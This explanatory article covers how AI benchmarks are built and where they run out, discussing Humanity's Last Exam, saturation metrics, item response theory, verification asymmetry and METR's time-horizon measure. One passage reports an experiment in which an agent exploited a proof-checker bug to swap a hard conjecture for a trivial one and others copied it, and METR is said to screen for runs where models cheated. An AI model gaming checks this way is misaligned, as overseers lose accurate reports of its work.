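# Measuring AI abilities that exceed human understanding

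## What is an AI benchmark, and what must its makers know?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and safety teams consult them before deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

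People normally write a benchmark's questions, decide which answers are correct and choose how to grade them. This works well while the test makers are better at the tasks than the systems they are testing. The leading models of 2026 match or beat experts on many tasks, so a test maker may now struggle to write a question that a model cannot answer, or to tell whether the model's answer is right. Measuring ability beyond that point is an open problem because each part of a benchmark depends on something that a person knows.

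### The parts of a benchmark

A single question or task in a benchmark is an item. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, sets out how items relate to scores, using the example of finding a way through a maze. The task M is a family of items, and each item μ is one particular maze with its own size, walls and goal. A distribution p describes how often each kind of maze turns up. When a system π attempts a maze, the scoring rule turns the result into a number R(π, μ), for instance 1 if the system reaches the goal in time and 0 if it does not. The same system may succeed on one try and fail on the next, so Burden defines performance as the expected value over tries, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. The headline score of a benchmark is usually the average of this quantity over the items:

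score(π) = Σ p(μ) · ψ(π, μ)

The makers choose the items, their weights and the rule R. Changing these choices can change a score a lot, even when the system stays the same.

To build an AI benchmark, its makers need a question worth asking, the correct answer, a way to grade the AI's answer, and some idea of how hard the question is.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the score is meant to measure. Psychologists call a test valid when it measures what its makers say it measures, but a test that is valid for one kind of test-taker may not be valid for another. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog would score zero, partly because it cannot read, so we would learn little about the intelligence of dogs. An exam designed for people could similarly make a language model look worse or better than it is.

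The makers put the answers they treat as correct into an answer key. The key may differ from the ground truth, the answers that are actually correct, whether or not anyone knows them.

Grading rules and test conditions can change a score greatly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and groups of four related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%. The software around the model also affects its score. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard setup and 97.7% with the provider's setup.

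A benchmark score is hard to interpret without some idea of how difficult the items are. If one system scores 80% and another 50%, the first is probably better, but Burden points out that both may be poor, because the items may all be trivial. Makers can judge difficulty themselves, or they can collect a human baseline by measuring how a stated group of people performs on the same tasks. They can also infer difficulty from models' results. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a grid of 19 models against 1,792 exam questions, with 39% of the cells filled in, and sorts the questions by how readily the models solve them. The resulting ranking shows which questions are difficult for models, and it may differ from the ranking for people.

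Burden also distinguishes performance, which the score records, from capability, the underlying ability that produces it. For mazes, one capability would be the largest maze that the system solves reliably, and that size should not change when the makers substitute easier mazes. Estimating a capability requires a good understanding of what makes an item hard, so most benchmarks report only the score. Performance and capability can differ in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its own capabilities index.

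### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent attempt to write a test hard enough for the leading models is Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released it in January 2025, when models already scored above 90% on popular tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented its 3,000 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and said they had designed it to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. A year later, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) fully described how they built the exam but no longer called it final.

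The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question was included in the exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and humanities and social science make up 9%, which reflects both the organisers' emphasis on hard mathematics and who took up the offer. Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M University supplied 73 of the 2,500 public questions, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026).

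Every question had to have a known, unambiguous answer that specialists would accept and a grader could check easily. About three quarters of the questions require a short, exact answer, and the rest offer five or more choices. The organisers barred open-ended questions, matters of interpretation and anything a quick web search could answer, and they required a written solution with each submission. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

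Each question then went to the leading models of the time: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

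Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the final selection. The pool shrank from 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates and eventually to the 2,500 public questions. The organisers also keep a private set to detect models that have merely memorised the public one. Reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full, and a later audit estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

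Grading the exam requires no expertise. A small model, o3-mini, compares each final answer with the key and is instructed not to attempt the problem. All the specialist knowledge in the exam therefore comes from the contributors, who supplied the questions and the key.

Early scores were very low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with tools such as web search and code execution, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. The first models had no tools, so the fairer comparison is between 8.0% and 60.9%. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm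 Artificial Analysis, already lists the original exam among the firm's "legacy" evaluations. The firm's current index includes a version called HLE-Diamond.

Some of these percentages also depend on how testers grade refusals. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, stood in when Fable 5's safety filters were triggered. Fable 5 ranked significantly lower on benchmarks where testers counted refusals as failures.

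### What the filter does to the sample

Discarding every question that the models of 2024 could solve changes what a score means. Suppose contributors send in 100 questions, and a model always answers 80 of them correctly, gets 10 right half the time and never gets the other 10. Its average score is 85%. The organisers then discard every question it answers correctly on one try, which removes the 80 it always gets right and about 5 of the 10 it sometimes gets right. On the remaining 15, the same model will average about 17%, because it still gets 5 of them right half the time. In Burden's notation, the filter has changed p so that nearly all the weight now falls on items where ψ is low.

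"Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design and attributes the few correct answers to the same inconsistency between runs. It also says that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% certainly did not estimate the share of expert knowledge it had.

A filter of this kind could also favor models that weren't used in it. Another system of equal ability but with different gaps would score above 17% on those 15 questions, because nobody had chosen them for being ones it got wrong. In this case the advantage looks small. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that wasn't used in the filter, got 8.5% on the text-only questions, and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet got 7.8% on the whole exam, both close to o1. The models of that period seem to have had much the same gaps. Most of the later rise in scores must therefore come from better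 models, with some unknown help from developers being able to see the public questions.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) had warned that questions aimed at the weaknesses of particular models may over-represent rare cases, and that their writers may focus on only a few of those weaknesses. Questions that are hard for models are also not necessarily hard for people, so someone would have to give the exam to people to find out how hard it is for them. For example, one item quoted by Live Science asks for the maternal great-grandfather of Jason in Greek mythology, which some classicists could presumably answer at once.

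### Four senses of "superhuman"

When someone calls a benchmark score superhuman, they may mean that the AI did better than the average person, the typical expert, the best person, or all people working together.

A claim about the average person needs a fair sample of ordinary people who take the same items under the same rules as the system, with proper instructions and a reason to try. Most early claims lacked this. By 2023 the human entry ranked 8th on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and 30th on SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension. Declerck and colleagues examined how those human scores were obtained. On six of the SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only 100 items per task, as little as 3% of the test that the systems took. Another task paid workers $3.60 an hour. On yet another, where each answer was true or false, the human error rate was 18.2%, which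 suggests a problem with the workers, the questions or both. Several tasks used the majority vote of five workers, so the human score did not measure how well one person would do. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence established neither superhuman performance nor human superiority.

Even a sound result of this kind holds only for the tasks in the test. One generation of AI models has helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but models of that generation still miss some of the easy items that Kelly and colleagues collected. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers.

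A comparison with the typical expert must use practitioners working in their own field, with stated time limits and tools. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick names his comparison group by setting the standard as whether an AI can match most human experts in the majority of intellectual work done on a computer. Humanity's Last Exam spans more than a hundred subjects, so no single expert is a sensible comparison for the whole test, and the table of results in *Nature* lists only models. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own domains, but that figure can't serve as a baseline without the number of experts, their fields and the test conditions. It also seems hard to reconcile with an audit in which experts disputed 15.4% of the answers.

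A claim that a system beats the best person should be tested against that person. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and its quiz system Watson played the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Declerck and colleagues contrast those matches with the vague baselines used in language research. But Burden asks how we should judge a chess program that could defeat a world champion and still lose to an amateur. Judging it fairly would require games against opponents of many strengths.

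Nobody can compare an AI directly with all people working together, so evidence that it exceeds them has to be a result that no one had managed to produce. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports, for example, that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release. The strength of such a result as evidence depends on how many people had tried to produce it and how hard they had tried. An exam with an answer key cannot provide this evidence, because someone already had an answer to every question.

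## Why would test makers be limited to what they understand?

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone deciding in 1970 to track the progress of chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. For decades the grades would have ranked the programs well, because the grandmasters were far stronger. In the late 1990s the method would have started to fail. Grandmasters don't always prefer the winning move, so a program stronger than its graders would have lost marks for its best moves.

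Chess programs can play each other, so nobody had to rely on the grades. Manheim worries about work that offers no such contest. If a model spots a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, the answer key will list the patient as healthy and the model's score will go down. Someone could discover the mistake by following up with the patient a year later. But if a model recommends a treatment that doctors wrongly reject, the patient never receives it, so nobody can see how well it would have worked.

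*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this worry. It describes a "post-comprehension regime", in which the usual way of building benchmarks no longer measures any significant improvement in the leading language models. In this regime, at least one of these tasks is beyond people: writing questions at the frontier, confirming answers, grading whole solutions, or telling a hard question from an ambiguous one.

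### The four conditions

To distinguish between the leading models, a question must be too hard for at least some of them, have a definite answer and be possible to write with reasonable effort. As models improve, only the leading experts in a field can write such questions, and there are few of them. Research mathematicians reportedly spent months producing a few hundred problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Writers can also make an old question longer or more complicated, but Marro and colleagues think this often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty.

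Someone has to establish the correct answer to each test question. A model can propose one, but the proposal can't serve as an answer key if nobody can verify it. Calculators, algebra software and AI assistants extend what a person can verify, but the person still has to use them correctly, interpret their output and trust that they work, which gets harder as solutions get longer.

Grading a whole solution is a separate problem, because an answer key may be enough to check the final answer but not the reasoning. A 50-page proof can fail at any step, so a grader must follow every step to confirm that the proof is correct.

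The last condition concerns difficulty. A question may look hard because it needs a new idea, leaves something out, requires background the reader lacks, or has no solution. Marro and colleagues argue that a person can usually tell these cases apart only by solving or nearly solving the question.

They sometimes write as if the regime had already arrived and sometimes as if it were still a prospect. By their own definition, it had not fully arrived by September 2026, because models were still improving greatly on Humanity's Last Exam, for which people wrote the questions and the answer key. Some of the four conditions also harm measurement more than others. People who cannot write hard questions with known answers may still be able to check a model's answer to an unsolved question, in which case measurement can continue.

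### The ceiling and the coverage gap

Test makers' understanding can limit tests in two ways. The first is a ceiling, the level of ability above which a test can't distinguish between systems. If the makers can only write items they can solve themselves, the ceiling will be at or near their own level. The second is a coverage gap, an ability that no test measures because nobody thought of it.

A chess test graded by grandmasters can't measure skill beyond what they understand. Games between programs remove that limit, but they still test only chess. If a chess program were also good at guessing passwords, no number of games would reveal it. A test can miss a weak ability as easily as a superhuman one if none of its items cover it, and making those items harder doesn't fix that.

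In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with a group of AI agents. Researchers asked the agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference, and a program checked the proofs. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and many of the others copied the trick. The program could check proofs of hard conjectures, but its makers had not thought to guard against an agent changing the problem. Genewein and colleagues expect such cases to recur, because people build automated tests around the behaviour they anticipate. Similarly, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that benchmarks often measure competence in "closed worlds", whereas claims about general intelligence usually imply an ability to cope with an open one.

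### What a useful item costs

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give an economic version of the argument. They use "ceiling" for a process, the gradual using up of the items that still tell systems apart. In their model, a system's benchmark score s depends on its true quality q:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is any systematic bias, such as a boost from questions that leaked into the training data, and ε is random noise. B stands for the validity of the benchmark. As B falls, the noise grows and the score carries less information. B is in turn a sum over the items:

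B = Σ ωⱼ · φ(θⱼ − c) · (1 − zⱼ)

Item j has a weight ωⱼ and a difficulty θⱼ, and c is the ability of the leading systems. The number zⱼ, between 0 and 1, measures how much developers or models have already seen the item or prepared for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals ability and shrinks on either side, so an item is most informative when the leading systems are about good enough to solve it. If two systems both solve 90 items out of 100 and both fail another 8, only the remaining 2 can show which is better.

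Let C(θ) be the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty θ. Esposito and Zhang assume that C rises with difficulty at an increasing rate. If C(θ) were θ², for instance, going from difficulty 10 to 11 would add 21 to the cost of an item, and going from 20 to 21 would add 41. Since a useful item has a difficulty close to c, each new one costs about C(c), and replacements become increasingly expensive as AI improves. The model also predicts that private companies will invest too little in benchmarks, because a company receives only part of the benefit of a good one.

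Esposito and Zhang assume the ever-faster rise in cost rather than deriving it from their model. They defend this assumption by noting that few people have both deep expertise and knowledge of how AI systems fail. They also assume that difficulty comes from the quality of the human experts who write the items, which is false when a program can generate hard items. Finally, they place all items and systems on a single scale of difficulty and ability. Two systems with different strengths may not fit on such a scale, since the same item can be easy for one and hard for the other.

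The evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals and supplies their work to AI developers. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That supports the claim that difficult expert work costs more, but showing that the cost will rise ever faster as models improve would require following prices over time. The tasks included training work as well as evaluation, so the data do not isolate the price of writing a benchmark item.

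The source also has an interest in the conclusion. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to the company's page for a companion paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), whose first author is micro1's chief executive. Micro1 sells expert work, so it benefits if its customers believe that such work will stay scarce and necessary. The pay figures may well be accurate, but data from a company without that interest would be more convincing.

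### When checking is easier than solving

A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* collects examples of this gap. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but almost anyone can quickly see whether it works. Where such a gap exists, people can grade work they could not have done, so it is wrong to argue that they cannot confirm the answers.

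Computer scientists call one large family of these problems NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" case has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 25 NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. In one of them, 3SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. A program can create a 3SAT puzzle with a guaranteed solution by choosing the values first and then writing only conditions they satisfy. It can check an answer by going through the list.

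This benchmark's makers need to understand the rules of the puzzles, but they never have to solve one. They can add variables until the best model fails, and the leading models of early 2025 scored below 10% on the larger settings. They can also choose a size at which some models succeed and others fail, where Esposito and Zhang's φ is largest. Making the puzzles harder takes almost no extra work. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives an even simpler method, in which the setter multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the factors, which the setter knows only from having started with them.

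These tests depend on nobody finding a fast method, and people can misjudge how hard a problem is. More seriously, a model's skill at 25 kinds of puzzle may be weak evidence of its skill at anything else. Yang and colleagues argue that these problems are broadly relevant because every problem in NP can be translated into them, but a fast translation between two problems does not show that a model good at one will be good at the other.

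For some tasks, checking an answer takes as long as producing it, or longer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade, Wei says, use tasks with an agreed answer that graders can check quickly, cheaply and reliably. Their success is therefore poor evidence that checking is easy in general, because their makers picked tasks that are easy to check. Wei also expects AI to improve fastest on these tasks, since developers can train on them most easily. If so, people will be able to measure AI longest in the areas where it is strongest, and will know least about its ability in medicine or strategy.

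An answer key can make a task look easier to check than it is. Marking a competition problem is trivial with the key, but somebody had to find the answer first. Test cases for a computer program similarly make checking quick because whoever wrote them has already worked out what the program should do.

How hard it is to check a piece of work depends largely on whether the checker is looking for one mistake or trying to rule out all of them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that finding a subtle bug in a large program is hard, but confirming a bug that someone else has pointed out is much easier. Confirming that the program has no bugs is far harder, because the checker must show that it behaves correctly on every possible input.

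Marro and colleagues build on this difference. They call a field "witness-admitting" if a wrong answer can be exposed by a witness of error, such as a counterexample or a failed test, that a person can check using only a small part of the answer. A person who could never certify a 50-page proof may still see that a counterexample refutes one of its steps. In the group's testing protocol, models search for such errors in each other's answers. Checkable witnesses make grading whole solutions more feasible than it first appears, but the grader gets a firm result only when a confirmed witness shows that the answer is wrong. If the models find no witness, the answer may still contain an error.

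In mathematics, people can sometimes leave the checking to a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Marro and colleagues object that much important work cannot be put into such a language, that the formal statement may be wrong, and that a formal proof too long for people to read would force them to trust the AI that wrote it. The first two objections are sound, but the third is weak because the proof assistant checks a long proof in the same way as a short one. People have to trust the proof assistant and the formal statement, but not the AI.

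### Questions that nobody has answered

People can ask questions far beyond what they can answer, as mathematicians often do. Marro and colleagues' first condition is therefore true only of questions that come with an answer key. Without requiring a key, test makers can find plenty of hard questions, but they will have more trouble knowing whether those questions are good.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran into this difficulty when they gave an AI agent 700 problems listed as open in a public database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI verifier narrowed the agent's responses to 212 that might be correct, and mathematicians then graded them. They marked 12 as ambiguous. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant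 to ask.

The remaining 50 were valid answers to the wrong question, often a trivial one. Some of the problem statements contained copying errors or omissions. More often, the agent had not been told the database's conventions and read a technical term in another legitimate sense. In one case, the database had copied Erdős's statement accurately, but the statement itself was flawed. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI solved one version of a vaguely worded problem before anyone was sure it was the intended one.

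These results support the claim that people cannot reliably tell a hard question from a badly worded one, even in mathematics, where checking is easiest. A proof assistant does not help. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes, it checks a proof against the formal statement it receives and cannot establish that the statement captures what people meant. However, the mathematicians did find the faults once they had answers to examine, often because a solution was suspiciously easy. So people can repair bad questions after models have attempted them, but doing so takes a lot of expert time.

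### What a community knows

Benchmark makers can pool questions from many specialists, so each question is limited by what the best available specialist knows rather than by what one author knows. No single contributor to Humanity's Last Exam could have written all of it or would be likely to pass it.

The Erdős problems show how large that difference can be. For 8 of the 13 meaningful solutions, Feng and colleagues found that the answer was already in the literature, although the database listed the problem as open. One was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had settled an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues concluded that the right expert could easily have dealt with any of the questions the agent answered. The database's "open" label meant that the people who had looked for a solution had not found one.

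Drawing on a community's knowledge takes work, though. The longest and hardest step for Feng and colleagues was finding out whether solutions already existed and whether they addressed the intended problem. During that step, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. Adding more people does not always help, either. Esposito and Zhang argue that 10,000 less expert evaluators cannot replace 100 highly expert ones, because the larger group would mostly produce items that the leading models already solve. They don't test this claim experimentally, but it is plausible for questions that depend on rare knowledge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment among the fields where more raters or stronger models may not replace experts. In those fields, checking an answer often requires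 the same training as giving one.

### Which limits remain

Marro and colleagues' first condition is the weakest as a general claim, because people can produce questions beyond their own ability if a program generates them or if no one needs the answer in advance. The conditions about confirming answers and grading whole solutions hold where checking is hard, as in much of medicine and law, or when someone claims that a large piece of work contains no errors. The difficulty of telling a hard question from an ambiguous one is more widespread, because it affects any question whose meaning depends on what a person intended, even if a machine can check the answer.

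The coverage gap would remain even if checking were easy and perfect, because checking applies only to the tasks that some person or program has chosen to set. Whoever chooses the tasks also gains influence. Esposito and Zhang point out that a company can improve its standing just by affecting which abilities a benchmark includes.

Genewein and colleagues call for tests of general ability that can measure performance beyond that of human experts and need little human input. They suggest contests between systems, AI systems that write tests for other AI systems, tests based on compressing data, and indirect measures such as gains in economic productivity. They consider it an open problem to turn these into a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence. Removing the ceiling on individual tasks is easier, and chess and generated puzzles already do it. A test of general ability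 also needs a way to choose tasks that does not depend on what its makers thought of.

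## What can a test say about a system that passes nearly all of it?

A score of 99 out of 100 gives little idea of how much harder the questions could have been before the system started failing. Item response theory, a branch of statistics used in designing exams, makes this problem precise by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers.

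### The ceiling in numbers

In a simple version of the theory, the Rasch model, the chance p that a system solves an item depends only on the difference between the system's ability and the item's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance p of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 95% when ability is three units higher. A tester learns most from an item when the outcome is hardest to predict. In the theory, this information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Esposito and Zhang assumed the same shape for their function φ. The information in a whole test is the sum of the information in its items, and the standard error, or typical error, of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

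Suppose a test has 100 items, all of difficulty 3. Its precision depends heavily on who takes it:

| Ability | Chance of solving each item | Expected mistakes | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 95.3% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.66 | 1.2 |

A system of ability 8 has about an even chance of getting full marks. Any stronger system would probably get full marks too, so a perfect score puts no upper limit on ability. It does give a lower limit, because a system of ability 6.5 would get every item right only about one time in 20. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that a system with a perfect score has an ability above 6.5.

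Adding items of the same difficulty improves the estimate very slowly. To measure a system of ability 8 with a standard error of 0.2, the tester would need about 3,760 items of difficulty 3, or 100 items of difficulty 8. Near a perfect score, a single item can also change the estimate a lot. The best estimate of ability is 6.9 for a system that answers 98 of 100 items correctly, 7.6 for one that answers 99, and infinite for one that answers all 100. The standard errors in the table also become unreliable there, because the uncertainty is no longer symmetric and the tester can put a rough lower limit on the system's ability but not an upper one.

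### How quickly benchmarks saturate

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

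Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this pattern in 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. The definition doesn't include human performance, because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

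To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, s₁ − s₅, and compare it with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The index S is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. A high index can also mean that the top models are equally bad. The researchers call that stagnation, and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

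The figure of about half depends on how the team calculates the standard error. Very large test sets would have tiny standard errors, so the team uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. Suppose the top five models on a 10,000-question benchmark score between 90% and 92%. The index is 0.78 when calculated with the square root, 100, and almost zero when calculated with the full 10,000. When the team tried using the full number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

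Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Benchmarks with more questions were also less saturated, but that partly follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. The saturated share rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old. That trend was too weak to rule out chance, though age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the team analysed all the factors together.

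Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, among the benchmarks that have not saturated despite long exposure. On the later ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 still has room to improve with the standard setup, but almost none with its provider's setup.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, tried to build a measure that would work for models of very different ability. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. METR's chart of this "time horizon" is probably the best-known chart of AI progress.

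METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's human time. An AI model then attempts each task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success p from the human time t:

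log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's overall ability, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which p is one half, or 2 to the power α/β. With time in minutes, a model with an α of 4 and a β of 0.5 would have a 50% horizon of 256 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 37 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

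By this measure GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the leading models doubled roughly every seven months. The rate depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

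METR's curve has the same form as the Rasch model, with human time as the measure of difficulty, so it has the same kind of ceiling. METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model solves and enough that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came close to the ceiling. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

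With so few failures left, each one had a large effect on the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. The human times for the longest tasks were also rough, because METR had measured only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was the last model METR plotted on that version of the chart. It was still possible to tell whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5, but the measurement was so uncertain that the chart could no longer show by how much.

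### Longer tasks without human times

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such a task, since some would have to leave their jobs to do it.

METR's update of November 2026 therefore relies on estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks. METR estimates that some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. Others are more open-ended, such as designing an evaluation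 or scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

Estimated times let METR raise the ceiling without finding people who can spend weeks on a task, but they also make the horizon depend on guesses about work that nobody has timed. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. If every human time were recorded as twice its true value, every horizon would also be twice too long, and the doubling time would not change. But if only the longest tasks had doubled times, the newest models would appear one doubling ahead of where they were, which is more than four months of apparent progress at one doubling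 every 131 days.

Measured times have a related weakness. METR counts only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest often give up. In HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, people succeeded on 61% of their attempts, and only 110 of 189 tasks had even one success, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). For the other tasks, METR used an estimate from the task's creator or someone familiar with it.

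ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than the others would have. This bias might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test it. Overall, the trend up to the old ceiling looks fairly reliable, while any single horizon is accurate only to within a factor of about two. It is unclear whether the trend is equally reliable for tasks with estimated times.

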